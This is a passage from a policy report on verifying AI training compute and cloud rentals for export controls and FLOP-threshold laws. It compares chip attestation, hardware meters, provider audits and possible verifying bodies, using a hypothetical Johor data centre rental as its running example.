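| Allocated GPU-hours | The cloud provider's control and billing software | The provider, with a countersignature from the customer | No, although a very large connected cluster suggests training |
| Hardware performance counters | The GPU | The GPU's key, if the firmware added the readings to its signed reports | Partly, from patterns in the work |
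| Energy | Sensors in the server, or the building's electricity meter | The server's security chip, or a sealed meter with its own key | Poorly |
| Network traffic | Network adapters and switches | Adapters and switches with device keys | Fairly well for a conventional large training run |

GPU-hours are the easiest measure to obtain. In the Johor rental's 737,280 GPU-hours, the chips couldn't have performed more than about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a 16-bit format or 5.2 × 10^24 in an 8-bit one. Both limits are below 10^25 FLOP, so the GPU-hours would be enough to show that the company hadn't reached that total on those chips that month, without anyone inspecting its work.

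Performance counters come closer to measuring the compute figure in the law. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory access, power and traffic between chips. But they were designed for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware, so an owner might be able to falsify the readings. Nvidia's attestation tokens don't include the readings, and its confidential mode turns the counters off. The readings are also hard to interpret when several programs share a GPU. Erben and colleagues note that GPU utilisation can't be measured separately for each program, so the readings would combine 16-bit training and 8-bit inference on the same chip.

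Energy use is harder to hide. If each H100 drew 700 watts, the Johor chips would use about 17,200 kilowatt-hours a day, and the electricity company would have its own record of that. But a climate simulation can also use a lot of power for weeks, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training.

Traffic between chips is better evidence of the kind of work they are doing. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas copies of a finished model can run on small, separate groups. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to restrict what a cluster can do. Groups of, for example, 128 chips would have fast internal connections, but their outside connections would be too slow to exchange training updates, though fast enough to send text to users. The Johor cluster would be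 split into eight such groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would need physical access to the equipment.

This approach may become less reliable as developers learn to train over slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small by current standards, but the method could be useful to someone avoiding a rule even if it is less efficient than training on a normal cluster.

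Software can combine several measurements to guess what a cluster is doing. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against users trying to fool them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could add pointless calculations to disguise the pattern.

Training and inference are also becoming less distinct. When a developer uses one model to write training examples for another, the chips are doing inference, but the Commission counts that computation as training if the examples stay private. A classifier could correctly label this work as inference and so leave it out of the training total, which should include it.

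### How a chip could sign its own count

O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip with a built-in meter, a protected area that collects the readings, and a private key that signs them. A monthly record for the Johor chips could work like this, with a running total added as an illustration:

1. The regulator records each chip's public key before the rental starts.
2. The meter adds every operation to a total that survives restarts and can't go down.
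3. On the first and last days of the month, the regulator sends the chip a nonce.
4. The chip replies with the nonce, its running total and its firmware measurements, all under one signature.
5. The regulator subtracts the first total from the last.

At 40 per cent utilisation, each chip's total would rise by about 1.03 × 10^21, and the 1,024 increases would add up to the 1.05 × 10^24 calculated above. If a chip gave no final reading, the regulator could assume that it had run at its peak rate all month, so the operator would gain nothing by disconnecting busy chips.

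The signature would show that the number came from a particular chip with approved firmware, but not that the meter had counted correctly, so the meter's design is important. A meter that counted clock cycles, as in the licensing proposal, might give much the same reading at 20 per cent utilisation as at 60 per cent.

Ansari compares three ways to build such a meter. The cheapest is to adapt existing performance counters. This offers the weakest protection against cheating, but he thinks it would suit domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate.

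James Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block would hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each would be exposed on the chip's surface.

The remaining option is to put a separate secure processor beside the AI chip, which is the idea behind FlexHEG.

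### FlexHEG's auxiliary processor

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would place the AI chip and a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor would monitor every instruction and all the data entering or leaving the AI chip. It could count FLOP without counting the same work twice, and sign a record of the total. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

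Such a processor is called "flexible" because it could support a range of rules. Besides counting operations, it could record hashes of the training data or help a developer prove that it had not, for example, done a training run above an agreed size. The designers recommend open-source security components, so that outsiders can check how the processor reaches its results. This would make it easier for a government to trust a device made in another country.

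Estimates of FlexHEG's readiness vary, partly because they refer to different versions. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. In 2025 FlexHEG's designers were "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expected early versions to compromise on security and said that strong physical protection could take several years. In April 2026 Ansari still placed FlexHEG in his "requires R&D" category, which he uses for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

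A trial version fitted to a few servers seems realistic within a couple of years of being funded. A version that could resist a government with its own laboratory is a much larger project. Ansari also points out that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor. CNAS estimates that secure on-chip mechanisms could take up to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres, so the Johor regulator couldn't expect to rely on this for the current rental.

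### Shavit's weight snapshots

A meter counts operations but doesn't show what they produced. Shavit's scheme would link the chips to a particular model using hashes of the model's weights, which firmware logs at random moments. It builds on proof of learning, an earlier technique in which a developer saves its weights during training and a verifier repeats short parts of the training to check whether the results match.

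Suppose the Singapore company saves the weights every hour for 30 days, making 720 intervals. At the end of the month, it gives inspectors a transcript containing these weights, the training data and the settings. The inspectors first check that the hashes logged by the chips match weights in the transcript. Then they choose seven intervals at random and repeat the training for each, starting from the saved weights. This would take about 1 per cent of the original computation. If the results match the transcript, the inspectors can calculate the FLOP from the size of the model and the amount of data, without knowing the chips' utilisation.

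Snapshots should also help separate training from inference, because weights change throughout a training run but stay the same while a finished model serves users. A chip that logged the same hash all month probably wasn't training that model.

Repeating the work is the difficult part. Rounding differences between machines can produce slightly different weights, so inspectors would have to allow some error, but not enough for a false transcript to pass. They would also handle the company's most valuable secrets. Cryptographic proofs that hide the data would be too inefficient at this scale, according to Shavit, who therefore suggests running the tests on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, but Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order".

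Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for a comprehensive version of Shavit's system wasn't yet available. Ansari similarly described the methods for testing a transcript as nascent in 2026, and put them in the same category as FlexHEG.

But a regulator might not need to verify every hour. Scher and Thiergart describe data centres keeping a register of what each chip did, then showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. If the Singapore company could account for 90 per cent of its time in Johor, the other 73,728 chip-hours would allow about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. That is about 1 per cent of the EU threshold, so the regulator could reasonably leave them unexplained. This would be less safe if the company had similar gaps at 95 other sites, because together they would allow enough computation to reach the threshold.

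### Adding totals across sites and providers

To notice those other gaps, the regulator would need to know that all the sites had the same customer. Suppose a developer rents ten clusters like the one in Johor, each from a different provider, and uses them for one training project. Each cluster performs 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP in the month. All ten signed records are accurate, and each shows a total far below the EU threshold, but together they add up to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds it.

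The regulator would need to match each chip's readings to an allocation record, then to the verified company behind the account, and add the totals for companies under common control. Chip identifiers alone wouldn't show that the ten records are connected, because the records would list 10,240 different chips. Totals for each building wouldn't show it either, because unrelated tenants might share a building.

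If the Singapore company gave up half its servers on 15 December, a single monthly total for the chips in those servers would mix its work with the next tenant's, so the chips would have to sign another reading at the handover. If both the data centre and a reseller reported the same cluster, the regulator could use the chip identifiers and dates in the allocation records to avoid counting it twice.

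Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's law originally defined large developers by their compute spending. The amended law instead covers "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. California uses the same test. Two companies with identical signed compute totals could therefore have different duties, and a regulator would have to check their accounts and corporate groups to tell which applied.

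A customer's total can be higher than the total for any one model, because a company may train several. It can also be too low if the company starts from a model that someone else trained. The Commission's annex counts the computation used to train existing weights when a developer builds them into a new model. If the Singapore company started with published weights that had taken 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, its month in Johor would bring the new model's total to about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, but its own records would show only a tenth of that. A signed hash of the starting weights could link the company's records to the original developer's, if that developer also kept records.

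## How far cloud providers can be trusted to report

Adding up a developer's computation across several providers works only if each provider names the right customer. A chip could sign a total of the computation it has done, but the provider decides which customer gets the chip and keeps the record of that decision. A dishonest or badly run provider could therefore report an accurate total under the wrong customer's name.

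### What a provider can see

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues read providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers. The table gives their findings on what providers know, and the last column applies them to the bare-metal servers in Johor.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Could the customer falsify it? | In the Johor rental |
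|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details and login addresses | Yes | Much of it | The Singapore company's papers and logins |
| Hardware requested and hours used | Yes | Hardly, if at all | 128 servers for a month |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance | Visible to the data centre |
| How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance | Hidden unless the tenant shares the readings |
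| Code, data and training settings | No | Not applicable | Hidden |

A regulator who distrusts the provider has little reason to trust its billing records, because the provider writes them itself. The billing data looks the most reliable in the third column because that column covers only cheating by the customer, who can hardly alter the data.

Providers could use power and traffic readings to guess whether a customer is training a model. Heim and colleagues think even the best classifiers' 5 per cent error rate may be too high for real use. A provider that classified 1,000 jobs a month would get about 50 wrong, and some customers would be falsely accused. The error rate might also be higher in practice, because researchers mostly tested the classifiers on jobs they ran themselves on a few types of hardware.

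### Confidential computing hides the work

The most convincing way described earlier to link attestation to a customer needs a confidential virtual machine, which hides the customer's work from the data centre and turns off the GPU's performance counters. This method would therefore give the regulator better evidence about the machine but leave the provider knowing less about how it is used.

Some customers want a cloud provider that can't read their data. Heim and colleagues point out that a government can't force a provider to hand over data that the provider can't read, which should reassure customers who rent from a foreign company.

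The provider would still know how many servers the customer had, for how long, and roughly how much power and network capacity the servers used. That is enough for the November rule, but less helpful for laws based on FLOP counts.

Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use the same hardware to prove selected facts, such as which dataset they used, to the provider or directly to a regulator. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that monitoring what customers do on rented hardware might still require advances in confidential computing.

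### What rests on the provider's word

Even with a joined record for the Johor rental, the regulator would still depend on the data centre for several statements:

- which account had each server, and when;
- whether anyone carried out the KYC check, and what it found;
- which servers have network connections to one another;
- whether the report covers every chip in the building.

The link between server and account matters most, because the regulator uses it to attach everything else to a company.

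The customer's signature helps when the customer and the provider want different things. A customer paying for 100 servers would probably refuse to sign for 128, unless it was part of the deception.

### An honest provider with a dishonest customer

Suppose the Singapore company does belong to an Osaka parent. It tells the data centre that it runs a translation service, but it is training a model under contract for a firm in Shenzhen.

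Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November rule also covers customers who train models for companies from the restricted countries or provide models to them. The data centre therefore needs to know who its customer's clients are, as well as who owns the customer.

The data centre might notice constant heavy traffic between all 128 servers, which would be odd for a translation service. It could then ask questions, but the traffic wouldn't show who had ordered the model. The delivery of the finished model wouldn't stand out either. A model with 20 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up about 40 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in 32 seconds. The company could send it to a storage account in Singapore and pass it on from there.

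Katten advises data centre operators to get written statements from customers about model training, and to sign contracts that let the operator audit, suspend or end the service. The statements are still self-reports, but the contracts would at least let operators act on their suspicions.

### A careless provider

Suppose instead that staff give six of the company's servers to another tenant at the start of the month and forget to update the allocation record. The data centre reports all 1,024 chips under the Singapore company. Attestation and location checks would find nothing wrong.

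If the binding required the customer's key, the mistake would show up at the next challenge. The 48 chips in those six servers could still sign their answers, but the Singapore company's signature would be missing. The bills might also reveal the mistake. If the billing department knew about the change, it would charge the company for 702,720 chip-hours, while the allocation record would show 737,280.

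Careless upkeep of the KYC file would be harder to detect. Data from the chips would not show whether anyone at the data centre had checked the customer's owners since the contract was signed. An auditor could notice an old date on the file, which is one reason to include that date in the joined record.

### A provider that joins in the deception

Suppose the data centre's managers know that the real user is in Shenzhen and agree to hide it. They sign an allocation record for the Singapore company, the company countersigns, and someone uses the company's key to answer every challenge. All the hardware checks would pass, because the managers have lied only about the customer.

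A cloud provider could more safely report a false customer name than a false quantity of computing, because hardware evidence would help expose the false quantity. If the provider reported only 700 of 1,024 chips, a regulator with a list of exported chips could require attestation responses from the other 324. If the provider claimed that the chips had been idle, its electricity bill would show that they had been running.

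Investigators would need evidence from outside the data centre to discover the false name. The Shenzhen developer has to pay somebody, so bank records might show money reaching the Singapore company shortly before it paid its own bill. An employee might also tell them, especially for a reward like the kind Egan and Heim suggest. Heim and colleagues suggest rules that a provider would have to follow to keep an operating licence or its access to advanced chips.

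They worry particularly about AI developers that own their data centres or have close financial ties to a provider. Both sides then profit from rapid progress and have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". A developer that trained on its own chips could sign an allocation record as both provider and customer, so the customer's signature would not provide an independent check.

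Some later research assumes that the operator may be dishonest. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the company running a cluster must prove to an auditor that it ran no undeclared work. The method covers data entering and leaving a declared cluster, but does not address undeclared chips.

### Compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computation each cloud provider supplies to each customer. They had in mind a possible US rule that would limit how much foreign providers could sell to non-US customers. The audit would have four steps:

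1. The provider collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records, linked to each customer's identifier. It adds utilisation or power readings if it has them.
2. It calculates the FLOP for each customer, using the formula given earlier.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares the result with the total chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or to an accredited auditor.

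Because the provider carries out all four steps, the process is closer to a detailed self-report than to an audit. The comparison in step 3 could reveal the six misplaced servers in Johor, but not a false customer that managers had entered in both sets of records.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as "medium", the same rating they give ownership checks. That seems fair if the provider is careless but too high if it colludes with the customer. They call the method "novel", because nobody yet uses it to verify export controls. They also call it "relatively invasive" and suggest limiting it to large customers in high-risk places. A customer could divide its work among several providers, so the method would probably also need a system for providers to share information, like the one US financial institutions use against fraud.

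An auditor could make the comparison more useful by adding records the provider doesn't control, such as the electricity company's meter readings, the customer's bank payments and the chips' signed responses.

Under the November rule, the auditor would instead need to know the most chips that each customer had at any one time. A customer that rented 1,024 H100s for two months would use as many chip-hours as one that rented 512 for four months, but only the first would exceed 12 million TPP. A report that gave only a six-month FLOP total could miss the violation.

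The provider's FLOP figure can differ from the developer's even when both are honest. Scher and Thiergart explain that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. A training run declared as 10^25 FLOP might therefore have involved 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on the chips.

The US government's Data Center Validated End-User programme required approved operators to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Holland & Knight notes that the November rule removed the programme.

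### Hyperscale companies and neoclouds

Hyperscale companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, run very large data centres in many countries. A rental worth $1.5 million a month would hardly affect their income but could matter a great deal to a young neocloud, so a hyperscale company has less reason to protect one suspicious tenant. However, its reports are less reliable when they concern its own AI projects or a developer in which it has invested.

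Both kinds of company must follow the remote-access control. However, American hyperscale companies don't need the new licence for chips going to Malaysia, because of the exception for US recipients. A Malaysian neocloud would have to apply, and BIS would decide case by case. Katten also advises lenders to write export-control conditions into their loans, which would give a neocloud's bank a reason to ask about the neocloud's customers.

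Foreign neoclouds also risk being put on the Entity List of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which restricts their access to US goods and might put a company that depends on Nvidia chips out of business. BIS warned in 2025 that it could list foreign companies for training AI models for Chinese firms if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

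But the threat of punishment can also discourage honest reporting. According to National Law Review, BIS now says that its 2023 rules already covered rentals to Chinese companies. A neocloud that handed over complete records for those years could therefore be giving BIS evidence against itself.

Hyperscale companies can afford more lawyers and engineers, and Heim and colleagues warn that costly duties could keep smaller providers out of the market. But a neocloud with five large tenants may know them better than a hyperscale company knows its thousands of customers.

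It isn't always obvious which company should report. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed, rents space in data centres and brings its own servers and chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Its landlords might know how much electricity it used, but Speedmatrix would have to supply the allocation record showing who used the chips, because the landlords wouldn't have one.

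Megaspeed's account of past inspections is also in dispute. The company said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The ministry now says its visits were routine and that it "has never cleared" either company, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. The ministry also hasn't announced any finding of wrongdoing. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to count its GPUs, but Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company hasn't disclosed how many it owns or which models.

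### Whether to use providers as intermediaries

Governments already make banks and airlines check their customers' identities, and Heim and colleagues want compute providers to play a similar role for AI. A single provider may serve many developers and already has most of the necessary data. Egan and Heim point out that it can also cut off a customer at any time. To protect confidentiality, it could keep most records to itself and report only suspected violations. That would work well with an honest provider, but a colluding one would never report a suspicion.

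Their argument also depends on scale. They were thinking of a small number of companies with tens of thousands of chips each, and they estimate that a developer would need to use more than ten providers to stay below a threshold set just above the largest current models. Under the November rule's much lower threshold, a tenant the size of the Johor company would need only two unconnected providers, and many more customers would need checking.

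Privacy law is another obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, which objects that KYC for cloud customers conflicts with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply that laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect people and place fewer limits on data about companies. This only partly answers the objection, since a company's KYC file contains its directors' passports and its owners' birth dates.

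Some computing never passes through a cloud provider. Ansari notes that providers' billing records don't cover chips companies run on their own premises. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites an argument that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control through a few large providers partly obsolete. That argument is a stronger objection to controlling how people use finished models than to monitoring large training runs, which still need many chips.

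A separate BIS rule in the Federal Register, on chip exports to China, already requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Regulators can hardly avoid relying on providers, because usually only the provider knows which customer had which server. But if providers had to send regulators a signed allocation record at the start of each rental, they couldn't quietly change their account after an investigation had started.

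## Who should run the verification service

If the Johor data centre signed an allocation record for every rental, somebody would have to receive it, compare it with the chips' responses and investigate any mismatch. Nvidia already does much of the technical work. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, Fleet Intelligence relies on Nvidia's certificates, reference values and attestation service, so a regulator using it would be asking the seller of the chips whether its own customers had diverted any.

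### Six powers

Checking a chip and its tenant involves at least six powers, which different bodies could hold.

| Power | Who could hold it | What a dishonest or hacked holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying device keys | The chip manufacturer | Certify a key that isn't in any chip |
| Setting reference values | The manufacturer, or a laboratory that reviews its firmware | Approve firmware with a hidden flaw |
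| Running landmark servers | The manufacturer, governments or auditors | Report false response times |
| Issuing results | Any competent verifier | Pass a bad chip or fail a good one |
| Revoking devices | The manufacturer, with regulators keeping their own block lists | Leave a stolen key valid, or make honest chips look suspect |
| Holding the register of chips and customers | A regulator or an auditor | Enter the wrong customer, or leak who rents what |

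Certification is the hardest function to take away from the manufacturer, because the key goes into the chip at the factory. The register contains the customers' names, so it is the most sensitive part.

BIS has only part of such a register today. Avellar and Grunewald explain that its licence applications and export filings give quantities and end users, but these records add up past shipments and don't show what is in a building now. BIS might know that 4,000 H100s had gone to Johor without knowing how many were still there. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to set up a central registry of serial numbers and owners, though somebody would still have to add the tenants. BIS would also need help from foreign governments to include chips that companies re-export from other countries, and some governments may refuse.

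### Nvidia

Nvidia has the best technical access of any candidate, since it makes the keys and writes the firmware. Its weakness is a lack of independence, because it earns money from each chip it sells and a customer that fails a check may have been about to order more.

Liability gives Nvidia another reason for caution. Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia isn't responsible for what resellers do with its chips unless it has "knowledge" that they intend to divert them. Running the verification service could give Nvidia that knowledge, and Nvidia would decide how hard to look into an ambiguous result.

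Infobae reports that Nvidia's board created a committee on national security and export controls on 17 November 2026, and that the company's compliance teams now report to it. A new chief compliance officer will report to both the board and chief executive Jensen Huang, although Nvidia hadn't yet filled the post when it announced the change. The chief security officer and a new vice-president for global intelligence and national security will also report to Huang. Infobae cites Reuters as saying that this concentration of power could raise governance concerns.

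Megaspeed makes those concerns more serious. Jensen Huang resigned in November and returned 11 days later. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that he had an affair with Alice Huang, a former top executive at Megaspeed. Even if the investigation into suspected chip diversion finds nothing, a regulator would have good reason to want someone else to confirm Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips.

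### Microsoft and Intel

Microsoft's Azure Attestation and Intel's Trust Authority services check evidence from protected environments on server CPUs. Either company could run a large verification service, but it would need Nvidia's certificates and reference values to check an Nvidia GPU.

Microsoft also rents out AI chips, so it would have a conflict of interest if it verified its own data centres. If it verified the Johor data centre, it could learn who a competitor's customers were and how much they rented. A neocloud would probably object to that even if it had nothing to hide.

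Intel has less of a cloud business to protect, but it isn't fully independent. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the company, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in it. Intel's service also doesn't issue a combined token when Nvidia's service is down, so it wouldn't work as a backup.

### BIS's budget and staff

BIS doesn't sell chips, and it can demand records and punish false statements. Its main problem is capacity. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives the agency's overall budget, and *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) gives the figures for its enforcement unit. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, was asking Congress for a budget increase.

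| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Kessler said his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The request would bring BIS to 1,077 positions, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It includes 38 specialised engineers who would help with licensing decisions and testify in criminal cases. Congress decides how much of this BIS gets. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full $450 million wouldn't close the gap, partly because the agency's technology is out of date.

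GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but that it had no long-term workforce plan.

BIS has limited capacity to check exports abroad. Aarne and Grunewald write in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that a single BIS export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The agency does about 1,500 end-use checks a year across millions of controlled items of all kinds.

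Software could do most of the routine checking. Challenging each of a million chips daily would mean about 12 checks a second, a small load for an online service. But if one chip in a thousand typically failed, BIS would have 1,000 failures a day to explain, two-thirds of the number of end-use checks it now does in a year. Most would probably be due to broken machines and network faults, but someone would still have to find the few with other causes.

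Other countries would also find it hard to accept BIS running the service. A Malaysian company might let BIS count its chips as a condition of buying them, but be much less willing to give BIS a current list of its customers.

### Private export auditors

Aarne and Grunewald propose that importers of certain goods hire a private auditor to look for diversion. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalise any that didn't follow them. BIS could make the audit a licence condition, or exempt a shipment from licensing if the importer used an approved auditor.

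The suggested verifiers are large accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, new specialist firms, and manufacturers. A manufacturer that audited its own customers would have the same conflict of interest as Nvidia has now, so BIS should not allow this.

The plan relies mainly on random site visits, in which an auditor would count the servers and pick a few for closer inspection. Auditors could also develop cheaper methods, which might include running their own attestation verifier. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited large sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 a chip. The Johor rental's share would be $2,560 a year.

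The 95 per cent figure is for a chip chosen at random, and most chips are at large sites. If auditors visited sites in proportion to their size, a site with only the 1,024 Johor chips would average 0.43 visits in six months, which gives it about a 35 per cent chance of being visited at all. Smugglers may well prefer small sites, so auditors would need to visit small sites in risky places more often.

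The budget also looks tight, at about $3,000 per inspection. That might pay for an auditor from Kuala Lumpur to spend a couple of days in Johor, but not for a team from Washington. Aarne and Grunewald call their cost estimates an upper bound, because competition should lead auditors to find cheaper methods. But since the importer chooses and pays the auditor, competition could also lead auditors to inspect less carefully. BIS could reduce that risk by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund.

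The plan would need few government staff. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, "with high uncertainty", that three people could start it in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. No accreditation system exists yet.

### An international agency

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and data centre inspections would be the last of its five stages. A related agreement would set up a chip registry with random audits and let countries import advanced chips only if they followed the agency's safeguards. This import condition would give Malaysia a strong reason to admit inspectors.

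An agency with many member states could be more acceptable abroad than BIS. This would matter most for an agreement between the United States and China, because neither is likely to accept a verifier that the other controls. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often make up for verification technology that isn't ready, if governments will allow them. But Belfield expects institutions like these to take years or decades to build, and his list of founding members for the network includes Singapore but not Malaysia.

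Avellar and Grunewald recount that the IAEA's early inspections followed a fixed routine at particular facilities, which contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI agency that sent challenges only to declared chips could similarly miss undeclared ones.

### Comparing the candidates

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has tested these bodies in the role.

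| Candidate | Independence | Technical access | Capacity | Foreign acceptance | Exposure to breach | Effect of an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Weak | Best | Service already running | Fair among customers, poor in China | Severe, with keys, firmware and results in one company | Could stop other verifiers too |
| Microsoft | Weak | Needs Nvidia's data for GPUs | Large | Poor among rival clouds | Could expose rivals' customers | Limited if another verifier can take over |
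| Intel | Fair | Needs Nvidia's service for GPUs | Service already running | Fair | Results, but not Nvidia's keys | Stops combined CPU and GPU results |
| BIS | Good towards chip sellers, but follows US policy | Needs Nvidia's data, but can demand records | Small | Mixed, and poor in China | One tempting target for foreign spies | Delays US enforcement |
| Accredited auditors | Depends on who pays | Site visits, but need Nvidia's data | None yet, but could grow with the market | Better if the firms are local | Spread among several firms | Another firm could take over |
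| International agency | Potentially best | Depends on member states | None yet | Potentially best | One target with many countries' data | Affects every member |

For the Johor rental, auditors look like the best choice for the next few years, with the other powers divided among other organisations. Nvidia would certify the chips. An auditor in Malaysia would check the attestations, visit the building and keep the register for its own clients. Other organisations would run the landmarks in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur. BIS would supervise the auditor and receive reports of failed checks, along with any customer records it needed for an investigation. Because the register would cover only the auditor's own clients, a thief who broke into its systems would not get a client list for the whole market.

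### Nvidia's root key

Whoever runs the service would still depend on Nvidia. If BIS built its own verifier, for example, it would check an H100's response by following the chain of certificates from the chip up to Nvidia's root key, the signing key that authenticates all the others. The verifier would have no other general way to distinguish a real chip's key from one that somebody generated on a laptop.

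Anyone who controlled the root key could therefore certify the laptop's key and put the laptop in Johor. The laptop would appear to BIS as a valid H100. An independent landmark in Singapore would correctly confirm that the laptop was nearby, so only an inspector on site would discover that there was no H100.

Website security has already had a failure like this. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Browsers accepted the certificates until browser makers stopped trusting the company.

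BIS would also need Nvidia's reference values and its list of revoked certificates, and any saved copies would go out of date if Nvidia's servers failed.

### Logs, several verifiers and split keys

A public log would make false certificates easier to find. Nvidia would add each new device certificate to a list that anyone could read and nobody could secretly alter, and verifiers would reject any certificate that wasn't on it. Major browsers use such logs for website certificates. The entries wouldn't need to name the buyers.

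An auditor could compare the log with production records. If a factory had made 1,000,000 chips and the log held 1,000,200 certificates, Nvidia would have to explain the extra 200. Some might belong to chips that failed a later test. A log of reference values would also help, because it would prevent Nvidia from quietly approving special firmware for one customer.

Using several verifiers would protect against a different failure, in which one of them is corrupt, hacked or offline. The regulator could send the same evidence to three verifiers and accept any result that at least two agreed on. If each were independently down 1 per cent of the time, the regulator would lack an answer for about 2.6 hours a year, compared with 88 with a single verifier. The verifiers would need to keep their own copies of Nvidia's data, because otherwise an Nvidia outage would stop all three. Even then, all three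 would accept a false certificate signed with the real root key.

Nvidia could make that key harder to misuse by splitting it. Five organisations might each hold a share, with any three needed to make a signature, so a thief with one share couldn't sign anything. This is practical for a root key, which a manufacturer uses rarely, to certify the working keys that sign certificates for individual chips. Splitting the working keys would be more awkward, because a factory can't wait for three organisations to approve each chip. The organisations would also need evidence that they were certifying a key inside a real chip.

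None of this would change the keys already in the Johor H100s. For those chips, the regulator could rely on an inspector's list of the certificates in the building, described earlier, and ignore any other certificates that chain to Nvidia's root key.

Future chips could be easier to examine if they used OpenTitan or Caliptra, open-source security designs that Ansari says FlexHEG's designers recommend. Outsiders would still need to check that the factory had followed the design.

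### Back doors and remote disabling

Chip owners and regulators both worry about who controls verification, because a company that can check a chip remotely might also be able to switch it off. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market, and asked it to explain the "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting material. The regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) cites China's laws on network security, data security and personal information, and mentions that some US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips.

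Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors for remote access or control. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argues that its GPUs shouldn't have them. It objects to controls that could disable a GPU "without user knowledge and consent", and notes that hospitals and air-traffic systems use Nvidia GPUs.

A location check doesn't need such control, because the chip can keep working whatever the result. Jacobs notes that Fleet Intelligence reports on GPUs but can't disable them or change their behaviour, which shows that the two functions can be separate. Reporting is also enough to meet Senator Elizabeth Warren's demand that every exported chip be tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to", quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

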